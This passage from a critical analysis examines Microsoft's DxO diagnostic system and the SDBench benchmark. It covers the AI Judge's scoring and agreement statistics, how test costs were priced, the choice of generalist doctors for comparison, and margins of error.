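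The invented biopsy was probably close to the truth too. The real BRAF result refers to histiocytes in a tissue sample, so the patient's doctors must have taken a biopsy. Perhaps that biopsy came from another part of the body, or the article did not report all the markers DxO requested. The woman did have Erdheim-Chester disease, which DxO had ranked second before receiving the IgG4 result.

The transcript is therefore good evidence that DxO can form a reasonable list of hypotheses, choose relevant tests, and drop its leading hypothesis when a result counts against it. It is much less informative about how DxO handles misleading results, because every invented result in the last two rounds pointed towards the right answer or away from a wrong one. A real biopsy of this kind of tissue sometimes finds only scarring, and the panel would then have had to decide whether to repeat an invasive procedure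 or rely on weaker evidence.

Judged by the value of information, the last round also looks a little wasteful. The panel had already decided on a biopsy that it expected to settle the question, so the leg X-rays could change the outcome only if the biopsy failed. They were cheap, and may well have been worth ordering in case the biopsy was inconclusive. But the panel's stated reason was that they could help to distinguish Erdheim-Chester disease from lymphoma, which the biopsy would do anyway.

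The panel approved the biopsy, citing a "tissue-proof rule" that presumably requires a tissue sample before certain diagnoses. Nori and colleagues do not mention this rule in their description of the roles. DxO's instructions are evidently more detailed than the published summary, and anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess the missing ones.

At the end, DxO asked the model whether it was sure, and the model repeated its diagnosis.

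### The hand-sanitizer case

Nori and colleagues used the case of the hospital patient who drank hand sanitizer to show how DxO works differently from o3 alone. With the plain prompt, o3 fixed on the idea that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

In its first round of discussion, DxO's panel raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to something toxic in the hospital, because of when the symptoms began. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, which the body produces when it breaks down the alcohol in some sanitizers. DxO gave the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

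This fits the value of information. A question adds almost nothing to the cost of a visit, so it is worth asking even if the chance of a useful answer is small. The case also shows a limitation of the three-condition example, which assumed that the right answer was already on the list. o3's main problem was pursuing the wrong explanation, and cheaper tests for antibiotic poisoning would have saved money without leading to the right diagnosis.

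In this case, DxO found an explanation that o3 missed by asking a question that made most of the expensive tests unnecessary, but a single hand-picked case can't show how often this happens. Nori and colleagues looked at "a variety of cases" where the two systems disagreed, but they do not say how many, or describe one in which o3 was right and DxO was wrong. There may be quite a few of those. Without a spending limit, a single panel on o3 solved only about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did alone, and that is the net difference after subtracting any cases that o3 alone solved and DxO did not.

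One case also cannot show that the roles were responsible. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so on a second attempt o3 might have asked about hand sanitizer and DxO might not have. A better test would run both systems on the case many times, then run DxO again without Dr. Hypothesis or Dr. Challenger. If DxO asked about hand sanitizer much less often without one of those roles, the team's explanation would be considerably stronger.

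Across all 304 cases, a single DxO panel without a spending limit also cost about $3,100 less per case than o3 alone. That is more than the $2,636 saved in the hand-sanitizer case, but a smaller share of the bill.

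## Scoring the diagnoses and pricing the tests

Microsoft bases its claim on the share of cases that DxO diagnosed correctly, as graded by the Judge, and on what the tests DxO ordered would have cost at one health system's published prices.

### Where the line falls between right and wrong

The Judge scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Doctors wrote the rubric, and the Judge's input includes the whole case file.

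| Score | Meaning | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the published diagnosis, or more specific without adding anything wrong | Yes |
| 4 | Right disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off; treatment would stay largely the same | Yes |
| 3 | Right general category, but with a major error in cause, location or type, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | No |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common with the published diagnosis | No |
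| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably harm the patient | No |

The cut-off depends mainly on whether the patient would get the right treatment. Suppose the published diagnosis is endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" as an answer that would lead to the same treatment, so it should score 4. "Fungal endocarditis" names the wrong cause and would lead to the wrong drugs, so it should score 3. The score of 4 is debatable, because the choice of antibiotic depends partly on the bacterium, and a strict grader might call the missing name a major error.

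The rubric also penalizes hedging, since a correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one scores only 3. Many earlier studies gave credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten, which can produce much higher scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of each of 50 recent CPC cases. The right diagnosis was in its top ten in 42% of the cases, but in first place in only 12%.

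### How often the Judge agrees with doctors

To check the Judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 answers themselves. Half came from the most accurate version of DxO, one for each of the 56 held-out cases. The other half came from the doctors in the study, with one answer picked at random for each case. The physicians disagreed with the Judge about whether an answer was correct only five times, and in four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict.

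Nori and colleagues reported the result as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two graders who both accept almost everything will usually agree even if neither reads the answers, so kappa measures how far they exceed that level:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.87 for the doctors' answers and 0.70 for DxO's.

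The 0.70 looks mediocre for graders who hardly ever disagreed. The preprint doesn't give the underlying counts, but with 56 answers in each set and five disagreements in total, the two kappas fit only one split: three disagreements about DxO's answers and two about the doctors'. This breakdown of DxO's 56 answers, for example, gives a kappa of 0.70:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
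|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 49 | 0 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 3 | 4 |

The graders agree on 53 of the 56 answers, or 94.6%. The Judge accepts 87.5% of them and the physicians 92.9%, so by chance they would both accept 0.875 × 0.929 = 81.3% and both reject 0.125 × 0.071 = 0.9%. Chance agreement is therefore about 82.1%, and

κ = (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821) = 0.70.

For the doctors' answers, raw agreement was almost the same, at 54 out of 56. But each grader accepted only about nine of those answers, so chance agreement was 73% and kappa was 0.87. The difference between the two kappas therefore comes mostly from DxO being right so often. Buckley and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained their own grading model. On one set of emergency cases, training raised the model's agreement with physicians but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

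The lower kappa does point to a limitation, the small number of wrong DxO answers the physicians had to check. Only two breakdowns fit the published figures. The physicians rejected four of DxO's answers in one and five in the other, and in both the Judge wrongly accepted at most one of the rejected answers. Four or five wrong answers are too few to establish how reliably the Judge catches DxO's mistakes.

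It matters little for the comparison with doctors, though. If the physicians' verdicts replaced the Judge's, DxO's lead of at least 40 cases on these 112 answers would either grow by three or shrink by one. A more serious concern is that Microsoft employed the graders, and Nori and colleagues don't say whether the graders knew which answers came from DxO.

Outside evidence also suggests that language models grade answers to these cases more strictly than physicians do. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models score CPC case answers that physicians had already scored. The physicians gave an average score of 88%, compared with 80% from GPT-5, 77% from Google's Gemini and 71% from Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians on 87% of the answers, while physicians agreed with each other on 92%. Their rubric was different from Microsoft's, so the exact numbers don't apply to SDBench.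 But the three models' averages differed by as much as nine points, which is a good reason to compare SDBench scores only when the same Judge produced them.

### Whether o3 favored its own answers

In 2025, the Judge ran on o3, and so did DxO in the headline results. This is probably a problem, because there is now quite a lot of evidence that language models rate their own answers more highly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Using a rubric did not eliminate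 this bias. The bias was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations.

Language models used as judges can favor their own answers even when a rubric's criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on tasks where a program could verify each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

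By contrast, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four clinical tasks, including CPC cases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that larger models tend to favor themselves less than smaller ones do, which might partly explain this result. But Ansari and colleagues also tested large, recent models, so size can't fully explain the difference.

The kind of answer being graded probably matters more. In Ansari and colleagues' study, models ranked whole answers and conversations on qualities such as usefulness and completeness, where style can easily influence a grader. The study also cites earlier work in which language models' preference for AI-written clinical answers seemed to depend largely on length and wording. SDBench's Judge compares a short diagnosis with a reference answer, and a diagnosis such as "Erdheim-Chester disease" reads the same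 whoever writes it. Self-preference can therefore affect the grade much less, although Pombal and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it disappears.

Microsoft's own check is the most direct evidence on whether the Judge was biased. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that a judge's bias can distort comparisons even when its overall agreement with doctors looks high, so it helps that Nori and colleagues reported DxO's answers and the doctors' answers separately. If o3 had favored its own answers as the Judge, the physicians should have found DxO answers that it wrongly accepted, and they found at most one.

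Self-preference is therefore a poor explanation for a lead of 60 percentage points over the doctors. It is a more plausible concern in the comparison of DxO on o3 with DxO on Gemini or Claude, where a few points can change the ranking. The physicians checked no answers from other companies' models, so we don't know whether the Judge scored those answers as strictly.

Nori and colleagues kept the same scale and cut-off in the 2026 release, so an outside researcher with access to the cases could check this fairly easily by grading one set of answers with judges from several companies and seeing whether the ranking changes. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it.

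### How the bill adds up

Nori and colleagues added cost as a second score, mainly to discourage test-takers from ordering every scan and biopsy available. The bill for each case has two parts:

- **Visits.** All questions and physical examinations come under a doctor's visit, at a flat $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so a test-taker who asks another question afterwards pays another $300.
- **Tests.** A language model translates each order into Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, the standard codes that US doctors use for billing. A program then looks up those codes in a 2023 price table from a large US health system, which had to publish its prices under a federal transparency rule.

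The system found a code for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated a price for the rest. Under the transparency rule, hospitals publish several prices for the same item, including a list price, a cash price and the rates negotiated with insurers. These can differ widely, and the team doesn't specify in the preprint which one it used, so the totals could be well above what anyone would pay.

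Because the visit fee is flat, the order in which a doctor asks questions and orders tests can greatly change the total cost. Suppose that two doctors ask the same six questions and order the same six tests. The first asks all the questions before ordering any tests and is charged $300 for one visit. The second asks one question before each test and is charged $1,800 for six visits, although both learned the same things.

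This pricing rewards a long interview at the start, which is how DxO works. In the *Science* study, DxO asked an average of 25.5 questions before its first test, while the doctors asked 5.6, and the roughly 20 extra questions added nothing to its costs.

Some of those questions can replace expensive tests. When DxO asked the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease about recent imaging, it got the findings of three scans for no more than the $300 visit fee. If it had ordered the scans, it would have paid for each one. A test-taker's bill can therefore depend on how it words a request as well as on the information it requests.

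The low price of questions is partly realistic for a machine, because a patient can answer a chatbot without taking up a doctor's time. The doctors in the study could have asked as many free questions as they liked.

The doctors may have had little reason to keep costs down. The preprint does not mention showing them prices or asking them to limit spending. DxO had Dr. Stewardship to look for savings, and in the Budgeted setting it also got price estimates. So the cost comparison is partly between a system told to save money and doctors who were not. Doctors with a running total on the screen might have spent considerably less.

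### DxO's bill and the doctors'

The table shows the average cost per case in both studies. The last column divides the cost by the accuracy.

| Study and test-taker | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 | $3,000 |
| 2025, DxO without a spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| 2025, DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |
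| 2025, closed-book doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| 2026, DxO, cheapest of three settings | 79.6% | $1,303 | $1,600 |
| 2026, DxO, middle setting | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,800 |
| 2026, DxO, most accurate setting | 83.2% | $5,431 | $6,500 |
| 2026, open-book doctors | 36.1% | $4,725 | $13,100 |

In both years, DxO's most accurate setting cost more than the doctors did, by 15% in 2026. That setting produced the 83% score in the headlines, while the settings that saved money scored about 80%.

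Press coverage tended to merge the most accurate setting with the cheaper one. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that DxO was more than twice as accurate as doctors while ordering fewer tests and procedures. This could be true of the most accurate setting if it ordered fewer but more expensive tests, but most readers would conclude that it was cheaper. EconoTimes separated the two settings, reporting that a cost-optimized version scored 81% at less than half the cost of "comparison systems". The middle setting's $2,241 is also less than half of the doctors' $4,725.

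The evidence for savings is much weaker in the 2025 study than in the 2026 one. In 2025, the budgeted setting cost $566 less per case than the doctors. Two extra visit fees would account for the whole difference. The doctors made one request at a time, which made it easy to switch back and forth between questions and tests. Nori and colleagues don't report how many visits the doctors paid for.

The two 2025 averages also cover different cases, because the doctors attempted only the 56 held-out ones. DxO without a spending limit appears to have cost about 7% more on those than on all 304. If the budgeted setting's cost rose by the same proportion, its advantage over the doctors would be about $390, not much more than the price of one visit.

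In 2026, the middle setting's cost advantage over the doctors was nearly $2,500. If that setting asked about 20 more questions than the doctors, as DxO's average suggests, each question would have to cost around $125 to cancel the saving. That is implausibly high, so the pricing of questions alone can't explain the result. Extra visits could explain some of the saving, but the doctors would have needed about eight more visits per case than DxO to explain all of it.

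Part of the change between the two studies comes from a 59% rise in the doctors' average bill. Reading about rare diseases may have given the open-book doctors ideas for more tests. If so, access to references improved their accuracy and made DxO look less expensive by comparison. Differences in the doctors or the prices could also have contributed.

Every DxO setting in the table, even the most expensive, has a lower cost per correct diagnosis than the doctors. This measure probably gives the most favorable reading of King and Nori's claim that DxO reaches the right diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". But it's a poor measure, because it rewards cheap guessing. A doctor who asked a few questions, ordered no tests and was right 5% of the time would spend $300 per case, or $6,000 per correct diagnosis, which is less than DxO spends at its most accurate setting.

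Comparing DxO's own settings is more useful. Going from the cheapest 2026 setting in the table to the most accurate one costs an extra $4,128 per case and raises accuracy by 3.6 points, or about $115,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may well be worth paying if the missed disease is fatal and treatable, but it clearly isn't if the treatment would be the same. The estimate is rough because 3.6 points is only about 11 of the 304 cases. For most purposes, the cheapest setting looks like the better system, and it also has the strongest claim to beat doctors on both accuracy and cost.

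### What the prices leave out

Nori and colleagues list many things their dollar figures omit. A test can be risky or painful, its result can take too long for a patient who is deteriorating, the local hospital may not offer the test, and an insurer may refuse to pay for it. The figures also exclude the costs of travel, maintaining the machines and a doctor's time to report the results. Prices differ between countries and between hospitals in the same city.

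The bill records the biopsy that DxO ordered for the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease only as a sum of money. The patient would also face a risk of bleeding and perhaps days of waiting, and she might reasonably prefer several blood tests at the same total price. A system that minimizes dollars would not account for that preference, although DxO's instructions do mention a preference for less invasive tests.

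The cost total also excludes anything that happens after the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is wrong. In practice, a wrong diagnosis can lead to useless treatment, further tests and a longer hospital stay. Leaving out these costs favors the doctors, who were wrong much more often than DxO. Including them might therefore increase DxO's advantage, unless the doctors would have recognized that they were stuck and referred the patient to a specialist.

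Nori and colleagues defend the figures as "first-order approximations" that are consistent across everyone they tested and so still show relative trade-offs. This is a good defense against errors that scale all prices equally, since doubling every price wouldn't change the ratio between DxO's bill and the doctors'. It works less well when the mispriced item is one that one side uses much more than the other, as with questions and possibly visits. The defense is therefore more convincing for the large savings in 2026 than for the 19% saving in 2025.

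The public version of SDBench calculates costs after the evaluation has finished, so outside researchers could presumably reprice the same encounters using Medicare rates, another country's prices or a charge for each question. If DxO's cheaper settings still cost less than the doctors under several reasonable price lists, the cost claim would be much stronger.

None of this would show what happens when a patient needs no tests. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study of 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, in which 24 AI systems wrote plans from the information the patient arrived with. At Medicare rates, the AI plans averaged $314 per visit, against $97 for the treating doctors' plans. Telling the systems to be cost-conscious narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In two-thirds of the visits the doctor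 had ordered no tests, and every AI system recommended some.

These systems wrote a single plan rather than investigating step by step, so DxO might do better, especially since one of its roles is to avoid unnecessary tests. But the result suggests that the extra spending from using a language model can be concentrated in ordinary visits, where the right decision is often to order nothing. Every CPC case involves a serious diagnosis, so DxO's savings on SDBench can't show whether it would order nothing when that is the right decision.

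## Choosing the doctors for the comparison

Microsoft designed the test, so a score of 80% or 85% means little by itself, and the claim depends largely on how far DxO beat the doctors. Microsoft chose general doctors who worked alone. It could have chosen specialists, hospital teams or doctors with AI tools, and some of these would probably have scored much higher.

### The 2025 and 2026 groups

For the 2025 comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practicing in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years of experience, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years. Each doctor got the 56 held-out cases in a random order and completed as many as possible during the study period. Most did not finish the set, and the random order kept them from all attempting the same early cases.

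The doctors completed 36 cases each on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses, or nearly 14 per case. At 11.8 minutes per case, a typical doctor worked for about seven hours and the group for about 150. Their average accuracy was 19.9%.

The best doctor scored 41%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than o3, scored 49.3% with only the baseline prompt, though on all 304 cases. The 41% probably overstates that doctor's ability a little, since it is the highest of 21 scores. If all the doctors had been equally good and had done 36 cases each, the top score would still have been about a third by luck alone. So some of the doctors were probably better at this than others, but none scored close to DxO.

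According to Сизов, the open-book doctors in the 2026 study were again primary care physicians and general internists working individually. The closed-book doctors' 22.3% is close to the 2025 score, so the low 2025 result probably wasn't due to chance in which doctors were recruited, unless Microsoft reused some of the same doctors' answers. Neither Сизов nor 박 gives the number of doctors in either condition, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 36.1%.

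Microsoft described the 2025 group inconsistently. The preprint's abstract calls them "generalist physicians", while King and Nori called them "a group of experienced physicians" in the announcement. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second omits that the doctors were generalists, which is the fact that most affects how to read the result. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* repeated the wording about experienced doctors. Some of the 2026 coverage was more precise. Reuters wrote of "general physicians", and Revell (2026) specified generalists in the headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

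### Cases that a generalist would refer

The news site TechCrunch objected in October 2026 that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard, and that neither took part. Both Сизов and 박 reported the objection.

Nori and colleagues had made much the same point in 2025, using the example of a patient with a complex, undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor's job is to form initial hypotheses and refer the patient to the right oncologist, who then oversees advanced tests that a generalist would not usually manage.

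Doctors can't refer patients in SDBench. If a doctor in a clinic realizes after four questions that the patient needs a hematologist, a referral could be an excellent decision, and the patient might have a diagnosis within days. In SDBench, that doctor has to continue alone or guess, and will probably get no credit either way. The test therefore partly measures how well generalists do a job they normally hand to someone else. This applies particularly to British GPs, who can't usually order a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, let alone specify which protein markers the laboratory should look for. The preprint doesn't report how many of the 21 doctors were British.

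The researchers' reason for recruiting generalists was the range of diseases in the cases. This is a better argument than it might seem. Any one specialist would be outside their own field for most of the 56 cases. To take some invented numbers, suppose that the cases fall evenly into ten specialties, and that specialists solve 60% of cases in their own field and 20% of the rest. A specialist who attempted all the cases would average

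0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%,

which is hardly better than the generalists. Specialists who saw only cases from their own field would score 60%. So recruiting specialists would have made little difference unless Microsoft had also matched them to cases.

Matching cases to specialists gives away part of the diagnosis, since a hematologist who is sent a case can infer that it is probably a blood disease. The simplest solution would be to let a generalist begin each case and choose the specialist. Generalists would also get credit for good referrals, and wrong referrals would count against the doctors, as they should.

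Another defense of the generalist comparison is that some patients can't readily see a specialist. As Сизов reported, King told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. If a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, a generalist is the right comparison. Nori and colleagues similarly point to doctors in remote and poorly resourced places. This defense is reasonable, but DxO's accuracy depends partly on ordering tests that a clinic without specialists may also be unable to run, such as MRI scans and tests of tissue for mutations.

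This seems the most serious objection to the comparison. The results show that DxO is much better than generalists at completing a difficult investigation, but not that it is better than the specialists who would normally complete it. Nori and colleagues don't claim to have tested that. They describe their figures for doctors as a "first-order approximation" and acknowledge that real generalists might refer the harder cases to specialists.

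### One doctor against a panel

Nori and colleagues also ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists", but they leave the question open.

The question is especially relevant to the 85.5% headline score, because the ensemble setting pools the work of several DxO panels, while each doctor's answer counted separately. Pooling can help people too. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined the answers of doctors and trainees who had worked independently on online cases. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine 85.6%. The cases were evidently much easier than the journal's, or the scoring more lenient, but the gain from pooling is large.

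Pooling diagnoses can produce the right answer even when most of the doctors are wrong. Suppose 14 doctors diagnose the same patient. Three name the right disease, and the other eleven split their votes among seven conditions, none of which gets more than two. The right answer wins with only 21% of the votes. Pooling fails when too many doctors give the same wrong answer, for instance because a rare disease looks like a common one, which must happen quite often in cases chosen to be instructive.

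Microsoft had nearly 14 answers per case, so it could have pooled the doctors' answers without recruiting anyone else. The preprint's appendix plots individual doctors' scores case by case, but Nori and colleagues report no pooled result. It would be useful to know how many of the 56 cases at least one doctor solved. The group could not have solved more than that by picking the best answer it had for each case, but it might have if the doctors had talked to each other and ordered different tests as a result.

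Pooling does not explain DxO's lead over the doctors, since o3 came within seven points of the ensemble without a panel. The objection is mainly that the doctors could have scored higher, though nobody knows by how much.

### Why Microsoft banned searching

Nori and colleagues (2025) barred the doctors from using search engines for three reasons. The doctors might have found the published cases, some search engines display AI-written summaries that might have contained hints, and the researchers wanted to measure what the doctors could do on their own.

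These are good reasons, but they led to a test that no doctor faces at work. David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT who co-founded a medical AI company, praised the study's methods in *Wired*'s June 2025 report but advised some caution because the doctors had none of their usual tools. Nori and colleagues list the same limitation.

The open-book condition in the 2026 study is the best answer to this objection. Looking things up raised the doctors' accuracy by about 14 points, so the ban on this probably lowered the 2025 group's accuracy a lot, but not enough to explain most of DxO's lead.

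If some of the open-book doctors found the original article about a case, 36.1% is too high. This can't have happened often, or the score would be much higher. If the doctors' search engines displayed AI summaries, some of the 14-point gain may have come from AI.

Some doctors now use chatbots to look things up, so it's debatable whether a fair test should exclude chatbots. The performance of doctors using a language model is a poor measure of unaided human ability, but a good measure of what DxO would have to improve on in practice. Neither the preprint nor the reports by Сизов and 박 contain results for such a group.

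### Effort and expectations

The doctors spent 11.8 minutes on each case and made about 14 requests, or one every 51 seconds, including the time to read the replies. That is quick for cases that experts find instructive. The doctors had no time limit, but they were told to complete as many cases as possible, which encouraged speed. Nori and colleagues mention no reward for being right. A doctor typing to a simulated patient after a day's work may not have tried as hard as with a real one.

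Effort may have mattered, since the doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was weak. Being thorough may have helped them, or better doctors may know which expensive tests to order. Either way, effort seems unlikely to explain a lead of 60 points. If every doctor had matched the best of the 21, the average would have been 41%, about half of DxO's score.

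The developers could also practice, refining DxO on 248 cases of the same kind with the right answers available. The doctors could not practice, and they did not learn whether any of their diagnoses were correct, so someone who made the same mistake in the first five cases had no reason to change course in the sixth. This difference may have helped DxO only a little, since o3 scored only a few points lower on the baseline prompt without such preparation.

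Expecting common diseases may also have handicapped the doctors. Medical students learn that when they hear hoofbeats they should think of horses, not zebras, meaning that a common disease is usually the better guess. The Stack alluded to this when it asked whether DxO was "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" Generalists need this habit because most of their patients have something common, but it misleads them in SDBench because the journal picks cases that are unusual or hard to recognize. A language model may have learned from its training data that a summary in this style tends to end in a rare diagnosis.

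The preprint doesn't say whether the doctors knew where the cases came from. If they didn't, some of their errors would have been sensible guesses for the patients they normally see. Knowing the source could have let them adjust for it, at least in part. An easy way to measure this effect would be to tell only half the doctors the source and compare the two halves' results.

### The 56 cases and the 304

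Comparing DxO's score on all 304 cases with the doctors' score on 56 made its lead look slightly smaller, if anything. On the same 56 cases, DxO's single panel got 47 right, which made it 4.2 times as accurate as the doctors and put it 64 percentage points ahead.

The sample is small, though. A standard way to calculate the margin of error for a percentage is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

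Here *p* is the share correct, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 47/56 and *n* = 56, the interval runs from about 72% to 91%.

The doctors' margin of error is harder to calculate. If their 764 diagnoses were independent, the interval would run from about 17% to 23%. But they all came from the same 56 cases, and if one doctor misdiagnoses a case, the next is likely to as well, so they contain less information than diagnoses of 764 separate cases would. At the extreme, if every doctor got the same result on a given case, the effective sample size would be 56 and the interval would run from about 12% to 32%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two.

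Even using the widest ranges, the low end for DxO (72%) is 40 points above the high end for the doctors (32%). The number of cases is therefore not a reason to doubt that DxO beat these doctors.

### How doctors have done on these cases elsewhere

Other research on CPC cases suggests that the doctors' average score of 20% is about what one should expect. Without that research, a score this low might suggest that Microsoft recruited unusually weak doctors or gave them an unusually awkward test.

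The most useful comparison comes from Google. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 CPC cases to 20 doctors in internal medicine. Two doctors read each case, and each wrote a differential diagnosis from memory. One then revised theirs using search engines and standard references. The other could also use a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis.

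These doctors had an easier task than the doctors in Microsoft's study. They received the case presentation all at once, and they got credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in their top ten. Working from memory, they still listed it in only about a third of the cases.

| Study | Doctors | How they received the case | Diagnoses allowed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Closed-book | Step by step | 1 | 19.9% |
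| Microsoft, 2026 | Closed-book | Step by step | 1 | 22.3% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Open-book | Step by step | 1 | 36.1% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Closed-book | All at once | 10 | 33.6% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Open-book | All at once | 10 | 44.4% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Open-book, with Google's model | All at once | 10 | 51.7% |

Internists with ten guesses got a third of these cases right, so it isn't surprising that generalists with one guess got a fifth. Looking things up added roughly ten points in Google's study, broadly similar to the 14 points in Microsoft's. Both results make it less likely that the chat window or a lack of effort explains most of the doctors' low scores.

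Google's study also tested doctors with AI, a group missing from Microsoft's study. They did better than doctors with search alone, but worse than the model by itself, which scored 59.1%. The doctors must sometimes have seen the right answer and left it out. So giving doctors a language model would probably have narrowed DxO's lead in Microsoft's study, but a doctor with DxO would not necessarily do better than DxO alone.

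The experts from the original conferences are another possible comparison. A CPC article first presents the case. An invited expert, called the discussant, then works through the differential diagnosis in writing before the article reveals the follow-up tests and the answer. Each case therefore already includes an attempt by a doctor who often has exactly the right expertise.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), from a Harvard project, introduced CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks built from a century of these conferences and from the journal's image quizzes. It also introduced Dr. CaBot, an AI system that plays the part of the discussant. Given only the case presentation, the system writes a differential diagnosis and can present it as a narrated slide talk.

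The researchers showed physicians discussions by CaBot and by the human experts without saying which was which. The physicians misidentified the source in 46 of 62 trials. Random guessing would have produced about 31 errors, so they evidently tended to mistake the AI's writing for an expert's, or the reverse. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality.

This is about as close as published work comes to comparing AI with specialists on CPC cases, and it gives no sign that the experts were far ahead. But it measured how good the discussions seemed to readers, and a fluent, well-organized discussion can be rated highly even if its diagnosis is wrong. So it doesn't show that CaBot was right more often than the discussants.

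CPC-Bench also shows why scores on CPC cases are hard to compare between studies. On 377 recent cases, o3 put the right diagnosis first 60% of the time. On SDBench it scored 78.6% with a plain prompt, even though it started with only two or three sentences about each case. The two projects graded answers differently, but the simpler explanation is probably that a test-taker in SDBench can order the decisive test, while a discussant has to commit before seeing it. In the case of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, DxO asked for a biopsy and a mutation test before answering, which a discussant could not have done.

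So a discussant who got 60% right might be as good as a system that scores 80% on SDBench. It also means that Microsoft's doctors could have ordered the decisive tests, but usually either didn't or couldn't make sense of the results. A doctor has to think of the disease to order the right biopsy, and most of the generalists presumably didn't.

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study from outside Microsoft, published in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1, a predecessor of o3, consistently outperformed physicians on other diagnostic tasks. The summary still recommends treating such models as aids to doctors until researchers have tested the models prospectively, on patients as they arrive.

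### A stronger human opponent

A fairer comparison would follow how hospitals deal with a patient nobody can diagnose. A generalist would ask the first questions and could then call on specialists, who could talk to each other. All the doctors could use their usual references and software. The researchers would pay them for their time, with a bonus for correct diagnoses, and tell them that the cases came from the journal.

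If the cases were not yet public, doctors could search freely without finding the answers, and no model could have trained on the articles. The journal's publisher has given Microsoft permission to use its cases, so it might agree to supply some before publication. At about three cases a month, collecting as many as the held-out set contains would take around a year and a half. Unpublished cases from several hospitals would be quicker to collect, but their diagnoses would need to be equally certain.

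Cost is not a convincing reason to leave teams out. Four doctors spending half an hour together on each of 56 cases would use 112 hours in total, less than the 150 hours the 2025 group spent. Specialists charge more and are harder to schedule, but Microsoft could certainly afford them.

The bigger difficulty is the number of cases. Fifty-six is plenty for distinguishing 84% from 20%, but a good team would be much closer to DxO. Suppose that the team solved 70%. Treating the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be

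1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/56 + 0.70 × 0.30/56) ≈ 15 points,

so the study might not be able to tell which was better. With 304 cases, the margin would fall to about 7 points. Having both sides attempt the same cases would help somewhat, because it removes the luck of who gets the easier ones.

The same cases should also go to doctors who use DxO. In Google's study, doctors using Google's model scored lower than the model alone. If the same happened with DxO, researchers should find out which correct diagnoses the doctors rejected and why.

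## Separating the orchestrator's contribution from the underlying model's

Measuring how much of DxO's score comes from Microsoft's program and how much from the underlying language model requires testing the same model on the same cases with DxO and with the baseline prompt, using the same Gatekeeper and Judge, because a comparison with doctors can't separate the two. Microsoft ran both versions in 2025 and 2026. In both years, the underlying model accounted for most of the lead over the doctors, and DxO's contribution varied widely between models.

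### o3 with and without DxO

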